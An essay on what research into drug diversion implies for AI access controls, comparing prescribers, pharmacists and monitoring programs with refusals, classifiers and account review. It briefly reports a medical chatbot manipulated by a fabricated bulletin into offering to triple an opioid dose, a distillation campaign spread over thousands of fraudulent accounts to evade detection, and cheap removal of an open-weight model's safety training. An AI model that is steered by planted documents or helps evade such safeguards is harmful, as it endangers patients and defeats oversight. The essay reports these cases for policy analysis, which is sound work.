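# AI systems as gatekeepers for dangerous capabilities: what research on drug diversion implies

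## How drugs and AI capabilities are kept behind gatekeepers

Some drugs that doctors use to treat pain, anxiety and other conditions can also cause addiction and death. Governments restrict who may make, prescribe and sell these drugs, which are called controlled substances in the United States. A patient must get them through a prescriber and then a pharmacist, and either can refuse. Both are gatekeepers, meaning parties who can prevent misuse by withholding something the misuser needs. Some of the drugs are still lost to diversion, the movement of a controlled good from its authorized channel to unauthorized use. Researchers have spent decades measuring diversion and what happens when officials try to stop it.

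Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models have recently become gatekeepers too. They decide, request by request, who gets to use dual-use capabilities, which can serve both helpful and harmful purposes. A model that helps a vaccine researcher might also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and a model that finds holes in a hospital's network so that its staff can fix them could find the same holes for a thief. The companies have only a few years of experience with these decisions. Which findings about drug diversion should change the design of AI access depends on how each system works and how closely the two resemble each other.

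### Controlled substances in the United States

Federal control of the domestic narcotics trade began in earnest with the Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914. In 1970 Congress replaced nearly all the earlier statutes with a single framework centered on the Controlled Substances Act. *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes two overlapping schemes in the law. Registration provisions govern the people and firms who handle controlled drugs lawfully, while trafficking provisions punish anyone who makes, distributes or possesses them outside the lawful system.

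The Controlled Substances Act sorts substances into five schedules by medical usefulness and by potential for abuse and dependence, with lower numbers meaning tighter control. Schedule I, which includes heroin and LSD, is for substances with no accepted medical use in the United States, and they are lawful only in federally approved studies. Schedule II drugs, such as fentanyl, can have a similarly high potential for abuse, but doctors may prescribe them. Most medicines are not on any schedule. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which runs the system, estimated in 2010 that 10% to 11% of US prescriptions were for controlled substances.

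Adding a drug to the list takes a long time. The DEA must first request a scientific and medical evaluation, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepares. The FDA's scientific findings bind the DEA, and if the FDA recommends against control, the DEA may not schedule the drug. Public comment follows, with an opportunity for a hearing. Plaintiffs in one federal case documented an average delay of about nine years in decisions on petitions to reclassify drugs. In urgent cases, Congress allows the DEA to put a substance in Schedule I on 30 days' notice for two years, and to extend that by one year. An unapproved, unlisted substance that closely resembles a Schedule I or II drug in structure or effect also counts as Schedule I if its maker intends people to consume it. *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction* (Gillespie and Oliva, 2026) adds that much of the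 power over these drugs lies outside the DEA, with other federal agencies and with the states.

Once a drug is on a schedule, almost everyone who handles it, except the patient, must register with the DEA. The aim is a "closed system" of distribution, in which an identifiable party holds the drug at every step and has to account for it. Registered manufacturers sell to registered distributors, which sell to registered pharmacies, which fill prescriptions written by registered practitioners. Registrants take stock every two years and keep records of what they receive and pass on. They must also look for suspicious orders, such as those of unusual size or frequency, and report them to the DEA. Each year, the DEA sets production quotas for Schedule I and II drugs. For certain opioids, it must estimate how much is diverted and cut the quota to match.

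The chain of accountability ends at the patient. Patients do not have to register because, in the DEA's view, drugs in their possession have left the closed system. A patient who gives pills to a friend may well be committing a trafficking offense, but no registrant monitors what patients do with their drugs.

Most patients' access to controlled drugs depends on a prescription. Section 1306.04 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), *Purpose of issue of prescription*, requires that a prescription for a controlled substance have a legitimate medical purpose and come from an individual practitioner acting in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for meeting these requirements, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription." An order that a doctor writes outside the usual course of treatment or authorized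 research is not legally a prescription, even if the signature is genuine, and a pharmacist who knowingly fills it can be penalized along with the doctor.

*Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019), an article in the trade magazine Pharmacy Times, describes the result as a system with at least two gatekeepers. The duplication makes sense because a prescriber can be careless, corrupt or fooled, and a pharmacist may notice things that never reach the clinic, such as a run of identical prescriptions from one doctor or a line of customers paying cash.

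According to the Congressional Research Service, the DEA can respond to breaches of these duties by sending a warning letter, imposing a fine, or suspending or revoking a registration. It normally has to offer notice and a hearing first. It can suspend a registration immediately only if it finds a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse, a standard that Congress tightened in 2016. Prosecutors can also charge a registered doctor as a trafficker. The Supreme Court allowed this in *United States v. Moore* (1975), which involved a doctor who distributed large amounts of methadone after inadequate examinations. Trafficking large quantities of certain drugs carries a sentence of ten years to life.

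Convictions are hard to win, though. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that once defendants produce evidence of their authority to dispense, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they knowingly or intentionally acted without authorization. Proof of bad medical practice alone is not enough. After the ruling, the Justice Department dropped its charges against the drug distributor Miami-Luken and its executives.

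A doctor and a pharmacist can both be careful and still miss a patient who saw three other doctors that month. Prescription drug monitoring programs fill this gap. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)* defines such a program as an electronic database that tracks controlled substance prescriptions in a state. Prescribers and pharmacists can look up a patient before they prescribe or dispense a drug. Many states legally require prescribers to consult the database before prescribing. Pew Charitable Trusts counted 41 states with such mandates in *When Are Prescribers Required to Use Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*, with different rules on which drugs require a check and how often. Some states exempt prescriptions for the terminally ill. Pew calls a mandate comprehensive if it binds all prescribers and covers at least every initial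 opioid prescription.

Prescription drug monitoring databases belong to the states, but patients can cross state borders. PDMP TTAC, the national training center for these programs, therefore favors electronic sharing between states in *Interstate PDMP Access and Data Sharing Alignment* (2021). It also wants an audit trail showing when each out-of-state query was made, who made it and which patient it concerned, so that the system keeps a record of its gatekeepers as well as their patients. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* notes that states have differed in whether and how they share data. Evaluations of the programs have found mixed results.

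### A request to an AI model

AI companies mostly build their own controls, which vary but usually have some parts in common. These controls apply when, for example, a user asks a hosted model, one that runs on the company's own computers, for help with a laboratory procedure on a dangerous virus.

The model makes the first decision about whether to help with a request. During training, the developer rewards it for helping with most requests and declining certain others, so it learns to decline them. Trained refusal costs little and can be quite fine-grained. For example, a model can explain how a vaccine works but decline to explain how to make a virus spread faster. But the model has little information beyond the conversation, so it usually can't distinguish a virologist from someone pretending to be one. A user whose first wording fails can also try another.

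Companies therefore add classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests or outputs and block or reroute those they flag. A classifier typically gives each text a score, and the company chooses the score at which it will act. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false refusals, or denials of legitimate requests. Because misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. If 10 requests in a million are malicious, a classifier that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 1,000 legitimate requests. Many of these will probably come from people who work on viruses or computer security, since their questions look most like the dangerous ones.

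When a classifier flags a request, some companies use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This gives a dishonest user less help than the best model could, while still giving some kind of answer to anyone flagged by mistake. Because each false alarm does less harm, the company can use a more sensitive classifier.

A single request often reveals very little, so in account review, automated systems and then staff search an account's flagged conversations for a pattern. The company can warn the user, limit the account or close it, and unlike the DEA, it generally doesn't have to hold a hearing. The weak point of account review is its assumption that accounts and people match one to one.

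Verified access lets some people past the controls. The company checks a user's identity and work, and users who pass get fewer refusals or a more capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programs.

All this depends on the company keeping the model on its own machines. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a host can monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, and withdraw the model. A company can also release an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer has none of those powers over a downloaded copy.

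### Where the two systems match

| Drug control | AI access | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Five schedules in federal law | Each company's own list of restricted subjects | Partial |
| DEA registration of every firm in the supply chain | None | No counterpart |
| Production quotas | None | No counterpart |
| Prescriber's decision about a patient | Trained refusal | Partial |
| Pharmacist's corresponding responsibility | Classifier | Partial: one company runs both the model and the check |
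| A milder drug than the patient asked for | Fallback | Close |
| DEA registration of researchers | Verified access | Close, but a company does the checking |
| Monitoring program that covers all prescribers in a state | Account review inside one company | No counterpart across companies |
| None: supervision stops once the patient has the drug | Supervision during use | No counterpart in drug control |

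Verified access is more like the registration of researchers than a prescription, because it is a standing permission. A prescription covers one drug for one patient, and the doctor has to decide again before writing the next, whereas a verified user may send thousands of requests after a single check.

Some people have proposed creating the missing register of suppliers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) argues for registration regimes for frontier models (the most capable ones) and autonomous agents (AI systems that act with little supervision). Hadfield reasons that law has to supply both the rules and the infrastructure for making and applying them.

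The pharmacist's row may be the most misleading in the table. A pharmacist holds a separate license and often works for a different employer than the doctor, so pressure on one does not automatically reach the other. With a classifier and the model it checks, the same managers oversee both. But independence also has drawbacks. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, traces gaps in US securities regulation to the fragmentation of gatekeeping among several parties, and suggests reforms to make them cooperate. A monitoring program is roughly this kind of reform, since it shows the same record to gatekeepers who never meet.

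Drug schedules also sort products before anyone has to judge a customer, which is hard to reproduce in AI. The way a patient words a request doesn't change which drug is in the bottle. But the same AI model that drafts cover letters also contains knowledge of virology, so the company has to sort requests instead, and a cleverly worded one might get through.

An AI system has become a gatekeeper for medicines in Utah, where a state pilot lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions on its own. According to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), the pilot excludes controlled substances, and physicians review only 5% to 10% of renewals in its final phase. The exclusion looks wise, because in January 2026 researchers at the security firm Mindgard gave Doctronic's public chatbot a fabricated regulatory bulletin, and it told them it would triple the standard dose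 of the opioid OxyContin. That chatbot is separate from the pilot's system. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman considers the pilot's legal basis unsettled.

### When gatekeeping works

Lawyers have a standard test for schemes like these. Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who did not commit a wrong but could have stopped it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent client. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, who carried the framework over to the internet, sets out Kraakman's four conditions. In slightly plainer words:

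1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers."
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, including how a gatekeeper's duties can complicate its relationships with honest customers. The conditions address when to impose a legal duty, a narrower question than when gatekeeping works. But reliability and the cost of detection matter just as much to a company that restricts access to its model by choice.

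Deterrence seems to fall short in both fields. Long prison sentences have not ended drug trafficking, and 105,007 Americans died of overdoses in 2023, though far from all of them died from drugs that had passed through a pharmacy. After a biological attack, punishment would come too late to help anyone, and some attackers do not expect to live long enough to face it.

Doctors, pharmacies and AI companies have mixed incentives, because they earn money by granting access but also have reputations to protect. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that society relies heavily on frontier AI developers to discover and reduce the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan thinks the threat of liability after harm occurs is an inadequate check on developers, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure beforehand that they look for and reduce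 these risks properly.

What a gatekeeper can detect, and how easily, depends a good deal on how well it knows the customer. Zittrain explains Kraakman's names for the possible roles: bouncers turn people away on simple signs, chaperones have a long relationship with a client and can judge more finely, and whistleblowers report what they find to the authorities. A family doctor is a chaperone, a pharmacist facing a stranger is closer to a bouncer, and a distributor that reports a suspicious order is a whistleblower. Most AI safeguards are bouncers. Verified access moves a company some way toward being a chaperone, but it requires paperwork from honest users.

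The phrase about market alternatives is the part of the test that matters most for comparing drugs with AI. If wrongdoers can go elsewhere, a gatekeeper may refuse all of them and still prevent no misuse. This is easy to overlook because gatekeepers rarely see where the people they refuse go next. As a rough model, suppose a gatekeeper refuses a share *r* of would-be misusers, and a share *s* of those refused find something equally harmful from another source. The gatekeeper then prevents *r*(1 − *s*) of the misuse. With *r* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.8, that is 18%. Refusing 99% of misusers raises the figure only to about 20%, while keeping *r* at 0.9 and halving *s* raises it to 54%. The formula overstates the benefit if the other source is more dangerous than the first, in which case refusing people can do net harm.

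Someone refused a drug may turn to another doctor, a relative's leftover pills or a dealer. Someone refused by an AI system may turn to a second account, a rival company or an open-weight model. These routes call for different remedies. A shared database can expose a patient who visits several doctors, but it doesn't affect dealers. Safeguards inside an open-weight model don't reliably prevent misuse either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. If an open-weight model already has a dangerous capability, a hosted model's refusal probably achieves little.

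The condition makes more sense as a matter of degree, because few things have only one source and a strict reading would rule out almost every gate. The alternatives may be worse, slower, more expensive or more likely to lead to arrest, and someone acting on impulse may not look for them at all. The condition can also hold for a time and then lapse. A company that has the only model capable of some dangerous task is a strong gatekeeper for that task until a rival releases an equally capable model without the safeguards.

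## Doctor shopping and requests spread over many accounts

Doctor shopping means getting overlapping prescriptions from several prescribers who do not know about each other. States created monitoring programs partly to expose it. AI companies face much the same problem when one user controls several accounts.

### Counting doctor shoppers

Before 2013, no one had published a national estimate of how common doctor shopping was in the United States. Estimates from single states and smaller samples ranged from 0.3% to 12.8% of opioid patients, depending on the place and the definition. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers” in the United States*, used records of 146.1 million opioid prescriptions filled in 2008 at about 37,000 retail pharmacies (76% of those in the country). The company that supplied the data had encrypted each patient's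 name, birth date and address and matched the encrypted versions, so the researchers could follow patients between pharmacies without learning who they were. The sample covered 48.4 million patients and nearly every active prescriber of controlled drugs in the country. The researchers weighted it to represent all 223 million opioid prescriptions filled that year.

Doctor shoppers can be identified by counting every patient above a cutoff, such as more than five prescribers in a year, but any cutoff will misclassify some patients because the number of prescribers a patient sees is partly luck. Someone who breaks a wrist, has a tooth out and finds the family doctor on vacation can see several prescribers in a few months, while a determined shopper may see few prescribers in a given year.

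McDonald and Carlson modeled the luck instead. They took the patients who had bought an opioid in the first 60 days of 2008, about 19 million after weighting, and counted how many different prescribers each one used in the remaining ten months. If patients all found new prescribers at the same average rate λ, and only chance separated them, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *n* prescribers is

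Pois(*n*; λ) = λⁿ exp(−λ) / *n*!

This fitted badly. A model with a single population predicted that about 19,000 patients would have more than five prescribers, and the real number was 359,000. A mixture of three populations fitted closely, and adding more did not improve it:

*P*(*n*) = π₁ Pois(*n*; λ₁) + π₂ Pois(*n*; λ₂) + π₃ Pois(*n*; λ₃)

Here each π is the share of patients in a population and each λ is that population's average number of prescribers. Both could vary with age, sex and whether the patient had ever paid cash, which keeps a purchase out of an insurer's records. The averages for adults were as follows.

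| Population | Share of insured adults | Average prescribers | Share of adults who ever paid cash | Average prescribers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.71 | 81.9% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 15.0% | 2.75 | 17.0% | 3.90 |
| 3 ("extreme") | 0.6% | 7.62 | 1.1% | 14.86 |

With the averages for insured adults, the formula implies that a rule flagging anyone with six or more prescribers would miss 23% of the extreme population, and that about two-thirds of the patients it flagged would come from population 2. Raising the cutoff to ten would reduce population 2's share of flagged patients to about 6%, but the rule would then miss 76% of the extreme population. Using their full model, McDonald and Carlson also found many misclassifications, and the false alarms and misses did not cancel out at any cutoff.

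Instead of setting a cutoff, the study gave each patient a probability of belonging to the extreme population. For example, insured women born in 1972 who saw exactly seven prescribers had a 47% chance of belonging to it, so the 437 women in that position counted as 205 members. This works well for measuring the problem but is less helpful to a pharmacist who has to decide whether to fill a prescription for one of those women.

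The extreme population identified by this method was about 135,000 people, or 0.7% of the 19 million. They averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers, and together bought 1.9% of all opioid prescriptions and 4% of opioids by weight. That was enough to give each of them the equivalent of 109 milligrams of morphine a day for the year. They bought 2.8% of oxycodone prescriptions, their highest share of any opioid.

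Thirty-two prescriptions from 10 prescribers is about three each. The average patient in the whole sample also filled about three opioid prescriptions that year (146.1 million divided by 48.4 million), so the number written by a presumed doctor shopper's typical prescriber would not have looked odd. Only the pooled records showed the total of 32. The size of the prescriptions was a faint clue, since they held about twice as much drug as the average, but so do prescriptions for patients in severe pain.

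McDonald and Carlson had no diagnoses, so they could not prove that any one patient was misusing drugs, and some of the 135,000 may just have had badly coordinated care. They call their estimate an approximate upper bound because patients differ in ways that the model leaves out. But the estimate could also be too low, because they could not link patients' aliases and their data left out drugs that clinics dispensed directly. Even if everyone in the extreme population was a doctor shopper, 96% of retail opioids by weight went to other people, so stopping doctor shoppers could have only a fairly small effect.

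### The regular doctor's share

Schneberk, Raffetto and colleagues (2020), in *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop*, studied about 18 million prescriptions to 3 million patients in California's monitoring program from 2008 to 2015. They defined doctor shoppers as people who had received prescriptions from at least six prescribers within six months, and about 1.3% of patients met this definition at some point. Their findings differed from the pattern that an average of three prescriptions per prescriber suggests, in which a patient goes from one stranger to the next.

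These patients got more than half of their opioids, measured by strength, from one main prescriber. Even while they were doctor shopping, the main prescriber supplied 40% and prescribers who saw them only once supplied 9%. An average shopping period involved 26 prescriptions from 10 prescribers. The main prescriber wrote 28% of prescriptions in such periods, which works out to roughly seven, compared with roughly two from each of the others.

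Eighty-eight percent of the doctor shoppers had received at least one prescription from an episodic prescriber, such as an emergency department or walk-in clinic, but those prescriptions made up less than 2% of their opioids. The patients would have lost very little if every such prescriber had refused. The gatekeeper who knew the patient best supplied the most, which casts some doubt on the idea that a long relationship makes for a better gatekeeper.

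Schneberk and colleagues also compared the shoppers with patients who received at least six prescriptions in six months from fewer than six prescribers. This second group was eight times as large, and many of its members also took high doses. If the aim is to prevent overdoses, searching for multiple prescribers will miss most of the people at risk.

The search can also turn up people who are doing nothing unusual. Picco, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation*, examined records from 562 general practices in the Australian state of Victoria, where the monitoring program alerts doctors when a patient has had four or more prescribers in 90 days. They found that 96% of these episodes took place within a single clinic. Many of the patients had probably seen whichever doctor was free. The study could miss visits to practices outside its sample,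 so the true share may be lower, but the finding suggests that having several prescribers doesn't by itself show that a patient is deceiving doctors.

Doctor shopping has since become much rarer in the United States. Strickler, Kreiner and colleagues (2020), in *Opioid Prescribing Behaviors*, tracked how often patients used at least five prescribers and five pharmacies within three months. Between 2010 and 2016 the rate fell by 62% to 95% in the seven states with reliable data, though the figures for two of them began in 2012. Opioid prescribing in those states fell by only 15% to 33%.

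Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, shows a similar decline. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Consistently Low Percentage of Medicare Enrollees Receiving Medication* (2023) reports that the number of enrollees who appeared to be doctor shopping dropped from 22,308 in 2016 to 1,626 in 2022. Part of the drop occurred because the definition counts only patients on high doses, and high doses also became less common. But the share of high-dose patients who appeared to be doctor shopping also fell, from 4.5% to 0.9%, so behavior changed too, at least in purchases that Medicare paid for. Monitoring programs spread during these years while doctors became more cautious about opioids, and the counts alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

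### Limits on cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in common cold medicines, is also used to make illegal methamphetamine. The rules on selling it are a good second test of pooled records because they rely on counting purchases, with little need for judgment.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines, and a federal law followed in 2006. Customers could buy only a limited amount and had to show identification and, in most places, sign a logbook. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares monthly changes in states that had just introduced restrictions with those in states that had not yet done so. The restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories that police discovered by about 36%, and production capacity within a state by about 26%. Capacity fell by less because the effect on the largest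 laboratories was smaller and statistically uncertain.

But they found no increase in the price of methamphetamine, no fall in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients, and no change in drug arrests. They attribute this to the availability of methamphetamine made elsewhere, much of it in Mexico. Fewer laboratories still meant fewer fires and less toxic waste, a worthwhile benefit, but the limits seem not to have reduced drug use.

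The data in that study end in early 2008, and the decline in laboratories did not last. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Drug Control* (2013) that methamphetamine laboratory incidents peaked at over 24,000 in 2004, fell through 2007 and then rose again. GAO attributes the rise mainly to a new production method and to group buying, which police call smurfing. Each member of a group buys no more than the legal amount, and a producer collects the total.

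By then several states had replaced paper logbooks with electronic tracking. A paper log doesn't stop a customer from buying more at the next pharmacy, whereas the electronic system links retailers across all participating states and alerts the clerk in real time to stop a purchase that would exceed the limit. In 2011 it blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states, or one for every 36 that went through. But in the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest, laboratory incidents rose steeply between 2007 and 2011, from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 114 to 1,006 in Oklahoma, and from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee. Blocking sales clearly had not solved the problem, although incidents might have risen even more without tracking.

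In one Tennessee case, a group of at least eight people used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the system blocked only one transaction. It correctly enforced the limit on each identity, and each identity had an almost perfect record.

Blocking also had a drawback that its designers may not have expected. Tennessee and Indiana had previously used systems that allowed purchases over the limit but reported them to the police, who could then investigate the buyer. After the switch to automatic blocking, hardly anyone exceeded the limit, and officers told GAO that suspects had become harder to identify. When a control stops each violation immediately, people can learn where the limit is, and investigators can be left without leads.

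Detecting doctor shopping and smurfing requires pooling records in different ways. A doctor shopper is one person who uses many gatekeepers, so collecting all of that person's records is enough. In smurfing, many people or false identities act for one buyer, and each person's records look innocent on their own, so an investigator has to find the connections between the people. Oregon and Mississippi instead required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, and methamphetamine laboratory incidents fell in both states afterwards.

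### The 24,000 accounts

The best-documented AI case is much more like smurfing than doctor shopping. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The purpose was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and says the developers got it through resellers.

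Training another model on Claude's answers is a form of diversion. The new model does not automatically learn to refuse what Claude refuses, and its developer may later release it as an open-weight model.

The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, but usage varied widely. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges, or thousands per account. MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek about 150,000. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

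The individual requests could look harmless. In one example from Anthropic, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, and thousands of office workers might write something similar. Anthropic could recognize the campaigns because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. Some accounts also shared payment methods or were active in a synchronized pattern. Technical data attached to the requests helped Anthropic trace the campaigns to particular companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to particular researchers. In some cases, other firms confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

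Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Police in Tennessee and Indiana lost this kind of information when automatic blocking began. An AI company that immediately bans every suspicious account may also learn less about who is behind those accounts. Waiting is easier to defend when the user is copying a model's coding skills than when the user might be making a weapon. Switching the user to a weaker model could be a reasonable compromise between waiting and banning.

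This evidence calls for some caution because Anthropic competes with the accused companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Its report doesn't estimate how many campaigns Anthropic missed or how many legitimate accounts it flagged. The biggest limitation is that distillation requires an enormous number of requests, while someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few good answers. A few requests on two or three accounts would leave far less evidence than 16 million exchanges. The case shows that a company can find a large coordinated operation by linking accounts, but it provides little evidence about whether the same methods would find one careful person.

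### What each level of review can find

A made-up example shows the value of pooling requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a malicious campaign, and these accounts are twice as likely as ordinary ones to make a certain kind of request. A single such request raises the probability that the account is malicious from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is too low to justify action. Twenty such requests from the same account would raise it above 99% if each were independent evidence. If they come from twenty different accounts, the probability for each account is only 0.02%. A classifier that judges each request separately never gets above 0.02% in either case.

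Real requests are not independent, however. A virologist who asks one question about viruses will ask many more, so twenty questions are far weaker evidence than the calculation implies. McDonald and Carlson's second population has the same problem, because some patients have several prescribers for good reasons. Pooling strengthens the evidence, but somebody still has to work out what ordinary heavy use looks like.

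| What the company reviews | Counterpart in drug control | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | One prescription | A request that is dangerous on its face | Any pattern |
| One account | One doctor's file on a patient | A pattern that develops over days or months | A user with several accounts |
| Linked accounts at one company | Police work on a group of buyers | Accounts with a common controller | Activity at other companies |
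| Records from several companies | Monitoring program | A user who moves between companies | Use of open-weight models, and users who leave no common trace |

Each step down the table also brings in more innocent people. Two hundred students who send versions of the same homework question from one university network will look coordinated because they share an assignment. So will the staff of a company whose accounts share a credit card. Similarly, the doctors in Picco and colleagues' clinics looked like separate sources but belonged to one practice. A link alone is a poor reason to close accounts, though it does justify looking at them more closely.

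In the California findings, doctor shoppers got most of their opioids from one regular source, and the other prescribers added small amounts. If AI misuse follows the same pattern, a company could learn more from thoroughly reviewing one heavily used account than from trying to identify every minor account connected to it. Nobody has published the data that would show whether it does, and the evidence from the Moonshot and DeepSeek campaigns is mixed. Moonshot relied on heavy use of relatively few accounts, while DeepSeek spread its traffic to avoid detection.

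### What AI companies share

AI companies have no equivalent of a monitoring program, but some of them exchange warnings, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The three developers in Anthropic's report are not members, and neither is Mistral, the leading French developer.

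All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The threats category is the most relevant to misuse across companies because it can include details about suspected actors and technical signs of their activity. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of known methods for defeating safeguards, and improved safety procedures. It does not report how many suspicious users members have flagged to one another or what happened to those users.

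Companies also share information directly. Anthropic says it is passing technical indicators from the distillation campaigns to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started to exchange methods of detecting distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

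Under these arrangements, AI companies share only what they already find suspicious, whereas a monitoring program records every prescription for the drugs it covers, including the great majority that nobody has any reason to suspect. The program can reveal the doctor shopper's 32 prescriptions because it recorded each one before there was any reason for suspicion. If a user's activity looks innocent at every AI company, no company has a reason to send a warning, and the pattern stays hidden.

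Another difference is that the law requires pharmacies to report to monitoring programs, while the Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes the exchange between its members as voluntary. In a later brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage responsible sharing, which suggests that companies still hold back some information that might be useful.

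### Privacy and competition

AI companies have some good reasons not to share their users' conversations. A prescription monitoring program needs only a few facts about each prescription, such as the drug, the amount, the date and the people involved. Conversations with an AI model can include a medical history, a legal dispute, an unpublished invention or a company's private software code. A shared database of them would invade privacy far more than any prescription database, and would be a very attractive target for thieves.

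People would also worry about who else could see it. Picco and colleagues note that only clinicians can consult Australia's monitoring programs, while law enforcement can also use those in the United States. If users believed that police could search their conversations at every AI company, some would stop asking legitimate questions about drugs, sex, politics or their own mental health, and others would switch to open-weight models.

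Because these companies are rivals, exchanging information about customers or agreeing on whom to refuse would generally raise concerns under competition law. A shared blocklist could shut a person or a small firm out of every leading model because of one company's mistake, and it could be hard to find out who made the mistake or to appeal. The blocklist could also protect the companies from competitors. For example, Anthropic describes distillation as a threat to national security, but it is also a threat to Anthropic's business. Regulators should be skeptical of a safety exchange that deals mostly with commercial copying.

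Neither objection rules out sharing. Competing pharmacies report their pseudoephedrine sales to a common system that the drug manufacturers pay for, but the law requires a record of each sale and sets the limit that the system enforces. No such law specifies which records AI companies should pool or when they should refuse a customer. A narrow statute could, for instance, allow companies to share account details connected with biological weapons but prohibit them from sharing anything about ordinary customers.

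Companies could also pool less data. McDonald and Carlson found doctor shopping on a national scale in data that contained encrypted identifiers instead of names. AI companies could send an independent body encrypted account details and a count of serious flags, and keep the conversations to themselves. The body would contact the companies only if the same person had flags at several of them. The data would not be anonymous, because anyone able to encrypt a list of known names in the same way could check for matches, but it would reveal much less than the conversations do.

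A scheme like this depends on users giving each company the same identity. McDonald and Carlson could not link patients who used aliases, and the group in Tennessee used false IDs to defeat a real-time system in at least 11 states. Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

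## Forged prescriptions and false credentials

False names and papers can also deceive a single doctor, pharmacist or AI company trying to judge one customer. A gatekeeper may check that a document is genuine, that its holder is who they claim to be, and that they have a legitimate purpose, but passing one check proves little about the others.

A pharmacist who sees a normal-looking prescription from a familiar clinic will usually assume, without checking each point separately, that the named doctor wrote it and had a medical reason. Prescription fraud makes one of those assumptions false and leaves the rest looking normal. For example, an organizer may pay people to visit doctors, describe pain they don't have and hand over the pills they are prescribed. Their identification and the doctor's prescription are both genuine.

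| Fraud | Check it defeats | What may still be genuine | Counterpart in AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or altered paper prescription | Document | The customer's name | An invented certificate or client reference |
| Stolen prescriber credentials | Person | The prescription's format, route and electronic signature | A stolen account or access key |
| Recruited sham patient | Purpose | The prescription, the doctor and the patient's name | A user who lies about what the work is for |

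A control can work as intended and still leave most fraud untouched. Tamper-resistant prescription paper, for example, stops some forgers but not people who fake symptoms to get a real prescription.

### From prescription pads to electronic signatures

A paper prescription used to be little more than a sheet with a doctor's name and signature on it. Forgers stole blank pads, made their own, or changed the quantity on a real prescription. A pharmacist with doubts could call the doctor, but a busy pharmacist would not call about every customer.

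It's hard to know how common forgery was, because a successful forgery enters the records as an ordinary prescription. The US National Survey on Drug Use and Health gives a rough idea. In 2012 and 2013, it asked people who had misused prescription painkillers where they got the most recent ones. Fake prescriptions were grouped with thefts from clinics and pharmacies and any source not on the list, and the whole group made up only about 4% of answers. That probably understates forgery, because the survey asked only about the immediate source. Someone who got pills from a friend may not have known that they came from a forged prescription, and one forger can supply many people.

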